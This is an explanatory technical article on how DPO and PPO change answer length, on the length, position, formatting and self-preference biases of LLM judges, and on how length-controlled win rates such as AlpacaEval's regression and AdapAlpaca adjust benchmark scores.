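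DPO sometimes shortens answers. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), DPO reduced the average response on Arena-Hard from 1,254 tokens to 921 when training started from an SFT model, and from 580 to 533 when it started from an instruct model. Win rates rose in both cases, from 9.9% to 38.5% and from 37.6% to 54.0%. The effect can also differ between benchmarks for the same model. After DPO, the answers from Liu and colleagues' Qwen2-7B-Instruct grew from 373 tokens to 437 on AlpacaEval 2 but shrank from 359 to 321 on MT-Bench.

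Whether DPO lengthens or shortens answers can depend on which responses are labelled as preferred. *VisualDeltas* (2026) built preference pairs for a model that reads images, using its responses to degraded copies of the images as the rejected ones. The model rambled when the images were degraded, so the rejected responses were longer, and DPO made its answers shorter. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) labelled its responses in two ways, once with GPT-4o as the judge and once by a rule that the larger model's response wins. DPO on GPT-4o's labels gave answers about 200 characters longer.

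PPO's effect on length varies just as much. It shortened answers on Stack once the preference pairs were balanced, and it left length unchanged when the reward was for harmlessness. Neither method inherently produces longer answers. Each tends to exaggerate the length preference it is trained on, which comes from the reward model in PPO and the preference pairs in DPO, and $\beta$ helps determine by how much. PPO has an additional source of length bias, because a reward model can favor long answers far more strongly than its training data does. When PPO's answers are longer than DPO's, the reward model is therefore the first thing to check.

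## What do AI judges reward besides quality?

Differences in length affect benchmark scores because LLM judges respond to length. They also respond to the order of the responses, their formatting, their tone and sometimes which model wrote them. Some of these biases affect PPO and DPO models equally and leave their ranking unchanged, but others can put one ahead when the two are equally good.

### How a verdict becomes a score

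Zheng and colleagues wrote a pairwise prompt for MT-Bench that researchers still use almost word for word. It contains the question, two answers labelled Assistant A and Assistant B, and instructions to compare them impartially on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge writes a short explanation and ends with A or B for the winner, or C for a tie. A script records only the letter. Many tests count a tie as half a win.

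The pairwise prompt includes instructions to ignore the order and length of the answers and the assistants' names. The prompt for MT-Bench's marks out of ten doesn't mention length, but it lists level of detail among the qualities to consider, so a judge following it has some reason to score longer answers higher.

One judge in *JudgeBench* (2024), adapted from an earlier project called AlpacaFarm, names the better response without explaining why, whereas Arena-Hard's judge first answers the question itself. Answering first can help because the responses being compared can mislead a judge. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. The number fell to 6 when they told it to solve the problem first, and to 3 when they gave it a solution it had written separately.

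The script cannot determine why a response won. Models that give the same uninformative reply to every prompt have scored highly on these benchmarks.

### Position

To test for position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn MT-Bench question twice. They then showed each pair of very similar answers to three judges in both orders.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
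|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

Part of Claude-v1's bias was towards the name "Assistant A". After the researchers renamed the assistants, it gave consistent verdicts 56.2% of the time, and most of its remaining bias favoured the second answer. The test was hard because even people could not always tell the answers apart.

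The cautious remedy for position bias is to judge every pair in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts agree. Randomising the order takes fewer judgments, and over many prompts the bias helps each model about as often as it hurts it.

### Length

To test whether judges favor longer answers, Zheng and colleagues devised a "repetitive list" attack. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased items before the originals. A list of five items became a list of ten that covered the same five points. A judge failed if it preferred the padded version.

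GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers, and GPT-4 failed on two. One answer explained how cells turn DNA into RNA and then into protein, and its padded version gave both steps twice. GPT-3.5 rated the padded version as more comprehensive, while GPT-4 identified the repetition.

GPT-4's good result was on duplicated items, which are easy to spot, and it can still favour elaboration. On AlpacaEval, telling a model to answer in more detail raised its win rate with a GPT-4 judge.

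### Formatting

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of formatting. They collected answers from seven open models that had a particular feature, such as bold text, and paired each answer with a copy that lacked it. For each feature, they gave 200 pairs to GPT-4 Turbo, the default judge for AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, and asked it to choose between the two versions. A judge with no preference would choose each version half the time.

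| Feature | Win rate of the version that has it |
|---|---|
| Bold text | 89.5% |
| Affirmative tone | 88.8% |
| Links | 87.3% |
| Emojis | 86.8% |
| Exclamation marks | 80.5% |
| Lists | 75.8% |

These preferences are very strong, given that the changes are mostly cosmetic. A link can tell the reader where to find more, and a list can make steps easier to follow, but it is harder to argue that bold text and emojis help the reader. Zhang and colleagues also found cases in which bold text led GPT-4 to choose the answer with the worse content.

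### Have the biases shrunk?

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) provides the clearest comparison over time, using the same tests on two older judges and five models from 2026. Each test altered a pair of responses in one respect and counted how often the verdict changed. A judge may also change its verdict when it sees the same prompt twice, so the paper subtracts the changes that occurred on plain repetition. The table shows the remaining changes per 100 verdicts. Most of the figures are approximate because they are calculated from rounded rates.

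| Alteration | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the order | 37 | 21 | 1–6 |
| Padding the worse response | 16 | 2 | 0–3 |
| Padding the better response | 7 | 4 | 10–19 |
| Giving either response an emotional tone | 16 | 30 | 29–39 |
| Adding an invented citation to the better response | 7 | 13 | 28–37 |

Position bias has almost disappeared from the newest of these judges, which include GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but the 2026 judges reject a better response when redundant sentences are added to it. They react to tone and citations at least as strongly as GPT-4o does.

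Some of these reactions are reasonable. The padding added nothing, so a human reader might also mark it down. The emotional versions may be less clear than the originals, and some of the invented citations were implausible. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that separating bias from sound judgement would require human verdicts on the same pairs or tests with real citations.

Smaller and cheaper judges still have a position bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench with each pair of answers in both orders, and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. The distance ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. A judge can be very consistent and still biased. Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts hardly varied when it saw the same pair again, but its distance was 0.125.

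The bias can also come back when developers build new kinds of judge. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. At the median, a judgement from one costs 1/37 as much as one from a 2026 LLM judge. All eight had a position bias, which changed an extra 8 to 24 verdicts per 100. Two were built on Qwen3.8-27B. Telling them that most people preferred the worse response changed 26 and 27 of their verdicts per 100, compared with 6 for Qwen3.8-27B itself.

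Recent measurements of length bias conflict. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) paired 50 answers with expanded versions about 2.8 times as long. The correct verdict for each pair was a tie. Llama-3.3 70B chose the longer version 44 percentage points more often than the shorter one, Gemini 2.5 Pro 40 points more often, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 24 points more often. GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter version by 12 points. Li and Xu used Llama-3.3 70B for most of their judging in October 2026, so their raw win rates may contain a sizeable length bias.

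Norman and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no link between length and verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, including Llama-3.3 70B. They used ordinary pairs of answers from different models, which differ in content as well as length, whereas Soumik compared each answer with an expanded version of itself. Such a low correlation is also a little worrying, because people tend to prefer longer answers, and a judge that agreed with people would probably show some correlation even without any bias of its own. Norman and colleagues warn that they used only one prompt and one measure. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) adds that judges able to read images are even more vulnerable to verbosity than to position.

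Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's tests. Given the same content, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Markdown formatting over plain prose by a margin of 76 points. The margin was 72 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 40 for Llama-3.3 70B and only 10 for GPT-4o. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and Lukassen and colleagues did not test formatting on the 2026 judges, so it is unclear whether this bias has since weakened.

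### Do people share the judge's tastes?

People often share these preferences, so not all of them should be called bias. A detailed answer can be more useful than a brief one, and headings make a long text easier to navigate. Zhang and colleagues compared the chosen and rejected responses in large sets of human and GPT-4 verdicts. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, like GPT-4, preferred longer answers, bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. The answers they chose averaged 192 words, 20% more than the 160-word average for those they rejected. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 was the judge, the chosen answers averaged 325 words, 36% more than the 239-word average for rejected ones.

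The two sets contain different prompts and models, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they are consistent with Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4 has the same preferences as people, only stronger, though they found that GPT-4 favored emojis and links and people did not. Soumik had two people judge 30 of the formatting pairs. They chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five LLM judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time on the same pairs. The gap is wide, but 30 pairs are too few to estimate it precisely.

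Supporters of AI judges often cite their overall agreement with people. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of the questions for which both named a winner, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. When Zheng and colleagues counted ties, GPT-4's agreement fell to 66%, against 33% for random guessing. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, that 66% is roughly 0.49. Newer judges have hardly improved on this, scoring between 0.38 and 0.51 in Norman and colleagues' tests on MT-Bench.

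Agreement also depends on how evenly matched the models are. It rose from 70% for the most evenly matched pairs to nearly 100% for the most unequal. A PPO model and a DPO model trained from the same SFT model are likely to be closer to evenly matched, which is where the judge is least reliable.

AI judges reward length and formatting more than people do, but removing every effect of length and formatting from a score would also remove some of what people value.

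### A judge's own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) calls it particularly concerning because it can directly undermine an evaluation. In an early study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. They concluded that they had too little data to tell whether the models showed self-preference. A fair test is difficult because rewriting an answer in another model's style may also change its quality.

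A judge's preference for its own answers matters less when comparing PPO and DPO, because the two models usually start from the same SFT model and neither is the judge. On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo is both judge and baseline. If it favours its own answers, every other model's win rate is too low, but this alone doesn't favour PPO or DPO.

### When the judge also wrote the labels

Scores can also mislead when the judge, or a closely related model, labelled the preference pairs. For example, GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback's pairs, and GPT-4 Turbo judges AlpacaEval 2. The labels reflect GPT-4's preferences, including any for bold text or long answers, and PPO and DPO both train the model to satisfy them. Whichever method fits the labels more closely will score higher with a GPT-4 judge, even if people would see no improvement.

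A reward model can pick up this kind of bias from a small share of its training pairs. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair that contained a list from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. It scored the version with a list higher 51% of the time, which is practically neutral. When they added pairs in which the list always won, equal to 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%.

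Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured how much a model gains when its judge is related to the source of its training data. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3 70B acted as both teachers and judges. In the main experiment, each teacher answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a student model on each set of answers. They then compared the students in pairs, with the two students' teachers as judges. If a student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, its win rate with its own teacher is 20% above the 50% average. The preference leakage score is the mean of this excess for the two students.

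With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, but about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. One possible reason for the near-zero score is that GPT-4o and Llama favor similar responses. If so, switching from one to the other wouldn't reveal a bias they share.

Those students imitated whole answers. Li and colleagues also tried DPO, with each teacher only choosing between two responses. The score fell to 5.2%, the average of 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2. When win rates are near 50%, this score means the two judges' figures for the same student differ by about five points. That gap matters if PPO and DPO are only a few points apart, although the estimate comes from one student model and one pair of teachers.

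The effect also appears, though it is smaller, when the judge is a relative of the teacher model. For students trained on answers from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the score was 23.6% with the teachers themselves as judges, 8.9% with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro.

The judges apparently couldn't identify their own students' answers, as they did about as well as guessing when asked directly. But a small text classifier could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the teachers had left a recognisable mark. Li and colleagues also used another model to rewrite the answers without changing their meaning. Removing the students' style reduced the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting reduced it to 9.8%. Much of the advantage therefore comes from surface features that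 judges already tend to reward.

Li and colleagues did not test PPO, so their results don't show whether PPO or DPO gains more from a related judge. That probably depends on how far each method moves the model towards the labels, and Ivison and colleagues' experiments with the KL penalty point to a match between judge and labels. Researchers can check a reported lead by repeating the comparison with an unrelated judge. If the lead shrinks, such a match is a likely cause, but a lead that survives may still come from a preference that both judges share.

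### Which biases cancel

A simple model shows when a bias affects the comparison. Suppose that a model $m$ has average quality $q_m$ and a trait $t_m$, such as length or the amount of bold text, and that the judge gives weight $\lambda$ to the trait. The log-odds that the judge prefers the model to a baseline $b$ are then

$$\log \frac{P(m \succ b)}{1 - P(m \succ b)} = (q_m - q_b) + \lambda\,(t_m - t_b)$$

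Subtracting the expression for the DPO model from the one for the PPO model removes the baseline:

$$(q_{\mathrm{PPO}} - q_{\mathrm{DPO}}) + \lambda\,(t_{\mathrm{PPO}} - t_{\mathrm{DPO}})$$

The second term is zero if the judge has no bias, or if the two models have the same amount of the trait, however strong the bias is. Even a weak bias can distort the comparison if the models differ enough. If both models are as good as the baseline, each should win 50% of comparisons with it. But if the PPO model's answers are longer and the extra length adds 0.4 to its log-odds of winning, it will win about 60%.

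A bias that shifts both models' log-odds equally can still change the gap between their win rates. Suppose the fair win rates are 50% and 40%, and the judge's bias toward the baseline's style lowers both models' log-odds by 2. Their win rates fall to 12% and 8%. The models are still ranked correctly, but the gap shrinks from ten percentage points to about four.

Position bias cancels out if the benchmark balances the order of the answers, and so does self-preference if neither model is related to the judge. Length bias often doesn't, because one method's answers can be much longer, as PPO's were in Singhal and colleagues' experiment on WebGPT. Formatting bias may not cancel out either, since PPO amplified a reward model's bias towards bold text and lists more than offline DPO did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. If the judge favours the same kinds of answers as the labeller, the effect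 cancels out only when both methods have moved equally far towards the labeller's preferences, which few comparisons check.

The direction of the error depends on both the judge and the models. Lukassen and colleagues point out that rewarding a trait leads to wrong verdicts only when the worse response has it, and punishing a trait does so only when the better response has it. The same padded answers could therefore help a PPO model with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge and hurt it with a judge from 2026.

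## How do length-controlled win rates work, and when do they fail?

A length-controlled (LC) win rate is an estimate of how often a judge would choose one model's response over another's if both were the same length. It has to be estimated because the responses usually differ in length. Dubois and colleagues use AlpacaEval's ordinary verdicts to estimate how much the judge's choices depend on length, then remove that effect from the score. The adjustment requires no new responses or verdicts. It also doesn't assume that the judge favors long answers, so if a judge penalizes padding, the adjustment raises the scores of models that pad.

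### The regression

A model can affect the verdict directly, through better or worse content, or indirectly, through longer or shorter responses. To separate the two, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression that predicts the probability $q$ that the judge prefers model $m$ to baseline $b$ on prompt $x$:

$$q = \sigma\Bigg(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b)}{\mathrm{std}\big(\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b)\big)}\right)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Bigg)$$

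The function $\sigma$ is the same as in the Bradley–Terry model, so the three terms add up to the log-odds that the model wins.

The model term is the same for every prompt. It measures how much better or worse the model is overall, after adjusting for the other two terms.

The length term divides the difference in length between the two responses to a prompt by the standard deviation of that difference across all prompts, then applies tanh, which is almost a straight line near zero and levels off at 1 and −1. Lengthening a response therefore changes the prediction a good deal when the two responses are about equal in length, but hardly at all when that response is already much longer. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ is positive if the model wins more often when its responses are longer, and negative if it wins less often.

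The instruction term accounts for prompts on which the baseline is unusually strong or weak. For example, if GPT-4 Turbo is especially good at coding questions, most models will lose on those however long their answers are. $\gamma_x$ describes the prompt's difficulty, and $\psi_m$ describes how closely the model's results follow that difficulty.

Setting the length difference to zero removes the length term, and averaging over the prompts gives the LC win rate:

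$$\mathrm{winrate}^{\mathrm{LC}}(m,b) = 100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\Big]$$

The length-controlled (LC) rate still behaves like a win rate, in that a model scores 50% against itself and two models' rates against each other add up to 100%. The fitted terms also predict the LC rate between any two models on the leaderboard, so researchers can estimate how a PPO model would do against a DPO model without running the judge on the pair.

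Dubois and colleagues first estimated the difficulty of each of the 805 prompts from the verdicts on every model. They keep those values fixed and fit the remaining coefficients separately for each model, so adding a model doesn't change the older scores.

Dubois and colleagues also add a weak regularisation penalty on large values of $\phi_{m,b}$ to stop developers from gaming the LC rate. A developer could cut every poor response to a few characters and leave the good ones at full length. Short responses would then always lose, and the length term would account for those losses, which would inflate the LC rate. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's responses, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the LC rate without the penalty was 25.9%. The penalty lowered the LC rate to 12.2%, because it makes the model term account for as much of the result as it can before the length term is used.

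### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a PPO model and a DPO model are equally good, and both are worse than the baseline. Each has a model term of −1.0 and a length coefficient of 0.8, and the instruction term is zero. On a typical prompt, the DPO model's response is half a standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the PPO model's is one standard deviation longer.

| | DPO | PPO |
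|---|---|---|
| Normalised length difference | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| After tanh | 0.462 | 0.762 |
| Length term (× 0.8) | 0.370 | 0.609 |
| Log-odds of winning (− 1.0) | −0.630 | −0.391 |
| Raw win rate | 34.7% | 40.4% |
| LC win rate, $\sigma(-1.0)$ | 26.9% | 26.9% |

PPO leads DPO by 5.7 points in the raw figures but ties with it in the LC figures, and the tie is correct here. Length control lowers both win rates because both models write more than the baseline. It would raise both if the baseline wrote more than either model.

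The example assumes a coefficient of 0.8. A real regression has to estimate the coefficient for each model, and this estimation causes most of the method's difficulties.

### Scores before and after control

Instructions to be concise or detailed greatly changed GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate and had a similar effect on other models. Dubois and colleagues calculated raw and LC win rates for each model. "Standard" means no extra instruction.

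| Model | Win rate | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Raw | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| | LC | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Raw | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| | LC | 21.6% | 30.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | Raw | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| | LC | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Raw | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| | LC | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Raw | 7.4% | 9.2% | 12.8% |
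| | LC | 15.8% | 19.3% | 22.0% |

Length control works very well for Mixtral, and it shrinks GPT-4 Turbo's range from 41 points to 10. It does much less for the other models. GPT-3.5 Turbo's range grows slightly, from 5.4 points to 6.2, although it shrinks by about a third in log-odds. Dubois and colleagues report that the spread fell from 25% to 10%, but they measure it as a normalised standard deviation rather than a range.

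Some of the remaining change in LC win rate may reflect real differences in quality, since a model told to be brief can leave out something useful. But the change is still large enough to affect comparisons between models. With no extra instruction, Claude 2.1 trailed the June 2023 version of GPT-4 by about five points in LC win rate, and it drew level when told to give more detail.

On the March 2024 leaderboard, length control mostly helped proprietary models, whose responses tended to be short. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 1,140 characters per response, compared with 2,049 for the baseline. With length control, its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and it gained 20 places. The models that lost the most places were open models that had undergone preference training. A version of Mistral trained with DPO averaged 2,616 characters, and its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, which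 lowered it eight places. Its responses were each the best of 16 samples, so DPO may not be the only reason they were long.

Length control also brought the leaderboard closer to Chatbot Arena's ranking by human votes. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across the 38 models on both. With so few models, the improvement is uncertain, and its p-value of 0.07 is slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.

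### Other ways to adjust

Dubois and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones that AlpacaEval's users had suggested. The length-balanced win rate is the average of two win rates, one for prompts where the model wrote more than the baseline and one for prompts where it wrote less. The length-normalised win rate is the raw win rate divided by a function of the average difference in length.

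| Win rate | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Sensitivity to length instructions | Gain from truncating bad responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 points |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 points |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 points |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 points |

The length-balanced rate is unreliable when one group is small. If a model wrote longer responses than the baseline on 780 of the 805 prompts, the other 25 would determine half of its score. Length normalisation is more reliable and is the least affected by truncation, but its results no longer behave like win rates.

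Chatbot Arena adjusts its human votes in a similar way. LMSYS, the group that ran the site, calls the method style control and described it in *Does style matter?* (2024). It adds four features to the Bradley–Terry regression that ranks the models: the length of the answers and their numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For length, the feature is built from

$$\frac{\mathrm{len}_A - \mathrm{len}_B}{\mathrm{len}_A + \mathrm{len}_B}$$

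A 20-token difference therefore counts heavily between answers of 20 and 40 tokens but hardly at all between answers of 500 and 520. AlpacaEval's formula gives both differences the same weight.

Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so most of the apparent effect of lists came from the greater length of answers that contain them. Style control moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

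Style control estimates one length coefficient for all models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates one for each. The shared coefficient uses far more data, and it can correct the score of a model whose own answers hardly vary in length. But it assumes that length helps every model equally, which may be wrong if one model's longer answers add examples and another's add repetition.

Both methods remain in use. Arena has since added a similar adjustment for tone, although its *Sentiment Control* warns that a positive tone may accompany better answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard of human votes that controls for length, formatting and loading time. *SP^2DPO* (2026), which presents a variant of DPO, reports both raw and LC win rates. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies AlpacaEval's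 regression to models trained with reinforcement learning.

### When length and quality can't be told apart

AlpacaEval's regression estimates the effect of length by comparing prompts where a model's response is much longer than the baseline's with prompts where it is about as long or shorter. If there are few prompts of either kind, the regression has little data for this comparison.

Suppose a model's responses are about 1,000 characters longer than the baseline's on every prompt, give or take 200. The normalised difference is then around 5, where tanh is practically 1, so the length term is practically constant across prompts. The model term is constant too, and the verdicts depend only on the sum of the two, so no number of verdicts can determine how much each term contributes. If the sum is −0.4, the raw win rate is 40.1%. The LC win rate is 26.9% if the model term is −1.0 and the length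 term is 0.6, but 40.1% if the model term is −0.4 and the length term is zero.

When a model's responses are uniformly longer than the baseline's, the penalty on $\phi_{m,b}$ favours the smaller length coefficient, so the model's whole advantage ends up in the model term and counts as quality. Dubois and colleagues added the penalty to stop the regression from attributing the losses of bad responses to their shortness, but it also prevents the regression from correcting for length in this case.

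Real models vary more than this, so the problem is usually less severe. It can still produce a false gap between PPO and DPO, because each model gets its own coefficient. In the worked example, the two models are equally good and both coefficients are 0.8. If the regression estimated PPO's coefficient at 0.6 but still matched its log-odds on a typical prompt, PPO's LC win rate would be 30.0%, and this error alone would put it three points ahead of DPO.

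An experiment with GPT-4 Turbo shows the opposite error. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had the model answer AlpacaEval's prompts at five specified lengths, then compared each set of answers with its ordinary ones, which averaged 364 words.

| Prescribed length | Average words | Raw win rate | LC win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 200 words | 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
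| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

The control works over the first four rows, where the raw win rate rises by 50 points and the LC rate by about 10. In the last row, the raw rate falls by four points and the LC rate by 18. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less consistent, which would explain the small drop in the raw rate. The larger drop in the LC rate looks more like a failure of the regression. Answers of 913 words are nearly always much longer than the baseline's, so the regression has to extrapolate to estimate the win rate at equal length.

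Even when lengths vary enough, the prompts on which a model writes more than usual differ in other ways from the rest. The model may write more about subjects it knows well, and so win more often on those prompts for reasons that have little to do with length. The instruction term can't fully correct for this, because it describes how difficult a prompt is for models in general. LMSYS acknowledges the same weakness in style control, giving the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps makes an answer both longer and better. It proposes a randomised trial as a remedy.

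### When length is worth having

The LC win rate removes the entire estimated effect of length, including any part that comes from useful extra text. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people want to compare models as if their responses were equally long. That comparison is reasonable if the extra text is padding, but the extra text may be a worked solution or a second example that the user needed.

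How much of an AI judge's preference for longer responses is justified depends on the responses being compared. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that AI judges gave longer responses higher scores, but this effect effectively disappeared when the regression included human scores for the same responses, so the judges were mostly rewarding quality that people also saw. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, reproduced on the Ecosyste.ms *alpaca_eval* page, when two responses differed by more than 30 characters, human annotators preferred the longer one 64% of the time and the original GPT-4 judge did so 68% of the time. If human choices were the standard, only the difference of four percentage points would be bias. AlpacaEval's developers don't draw that conclusion, because they suspect that the annotators were also biased towards long answers.

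The worked example shows what is at stake for PPO and DPO. Suppose that half of the length coefficient of 0.8 reflects useful detail and half reflects bias. A fair score would keep the useful half:

$$\sigma(-1.0 + 0.4\times 0.462) = 30.7\%, \qquad \sigma(-1.0 + 0.4\times 0.762) = 33.3\%$$

PPO should then lead by 2.6 points, but the LC win rates would still show a tie. We can't determine the right share from the verdicts alone, for the same reason that we can't determine the length penalty in training from preference pairs.

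### Matching lengths instead

A researcher can avoid the regression by comparing only responses of similar length, but this discards many comparisons. *reWordBench* (2025) tested whether a new kind of reward model improved responses or merely lengthened them. It kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most three tokens, which left 100 to 250 pairs in each setting. The new reward model won 58%, 57% and 52% of them. With so few pairs, the standard error is three to five points, so the 52% result is indistinguishable from a tie.

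Hu and colleagues keep every prompt and match lengths by changing the baseline's response. Their method, AdapAlpaca, uses the five sets of GPT-4 Turbo answers written at prescribed lengths. It pairs a 150-word response with a reference of up to 200 words, and a 450-word response with one of 400 to 600 words. The judge compares each pair as usual, and the result needs no correction afterwards.

They tested this against the judgments of 25 people who work on language models in industry or research. Five of them rated each batch of about 100 comparisons. The responses came from models told to be concise, to be detailed, or to follow a "quality enhancement" prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic.

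| Model and instruction | People, usual reference | LC win rate | People, matched reference | AI judge, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, quality prompt | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |
| Llama-3-70B, concise | 5.7% | 25.7% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, concise | 9.2% | 31.0% | 8.6% | 7.4% |

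The LC win rate is meant to predict which responses people would prefer at equal length, so it is better tested against human verdicts on length-matched responses. By that test, it is 5.6 points too high for concise GPT-4 Turbo and 1.9 points too low for detailed answers. Hu and colleagues conclude that the LC win rate is badly misaligned with human preference, but they emphasise the gap between 10.8% and 35.2%, and the people in the first column saw responses of unequal length.

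The length-controlled win rate fails elsewhere in the table. For the quality prompt it is 9.5 points too low, so it seems to have removed improvements that people still saw at similar length. For concise answers from Llama and Qwen it is too high by 18 and 22 points. Comparing those answers with shorter references hardly changed people's opinion of them, which suggests that they had weaknesses besides being short. When every response is short and many also lack substance, the regression can easily attribute the lack of substance to length.

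AdapAlpaca has its own weaknesses. Its length bands are 200 words wide, so a 20-word answer can be compared with a 190-word reference, and a model can still gain by writing more within a band. Hu and colleagues point out that writing to a prescribed length may change the quality of the reference, and that GPT-4 Turbo both writes the references and judges the answers. In the last two columns, the judge agrees closely with people, which shows that it is reliable on these pairs but not that the pairs are fairly matched.

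### How much of DPO's gain is length?

Hu and colleagues used their method to measure how much of DPO's improvement depends on longer answers. They compared two versions of each of the three sizes of TÜLU 2, a family of open models: the SFT version and the version further trained with DPO. DPO lengthened the average answer from 204 words to 283 in the smallest model, from 193 to 277 in the middle one and from 184 to 267 in the largest.

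| Size | Reference | SFT | SFT + DPO | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Usual | 3.60% | 8.33% | 4.73 | 0.889 |
| | Matched | 5.84% | 9.04% | 3.20 | 0.472 |
| 13B | Usual | 4.35% | 10.82% | 6.47 | 0.981 |
| | Matched | 8.07% | 13.17% | 5.10 | 0.547 |
| 70B | Usual | 7.34% | 15.67% | 8.33 | 0.853 |
| | Matched | 10.94% | 17.90% | 6.96 | 0.574 |

Measured in percentage points, 68% of the smallest model's gain (3.20 of 4.73 points) remains after matching, compared with 79% for the middle model and 84% for the largest. These shares overstate how much of the improvement remains, because matching also raises the SFT models' win rates, and the same improvement adds more points to a model that wins 8% of the time than to one that wins 4%.

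Log-odds avoid this problem, and they are also the scale on which the Bradley–Terry model and the LC regression add up their terms. For the 7B model, the gains are

$$\text{usual: } \log\frac{0.0833}{0.9167} - \log\frac{0.0360}{0.9640} = -2.398 + 3.288 = 0.889$$

$$\text{matched: } \log\frac{0.0904}{0.9096} - \log\frac{0.0584}{0.9416} = -2.309 + 2.780 = 0.472$$

When the references are of similar length, 0.472/0.889, or 53%, of DPO's apparent gain remains. The same calculation gives 56% for the 13B model and 67% for the 70B model, so between a third and a half of the apparent gain disappears.

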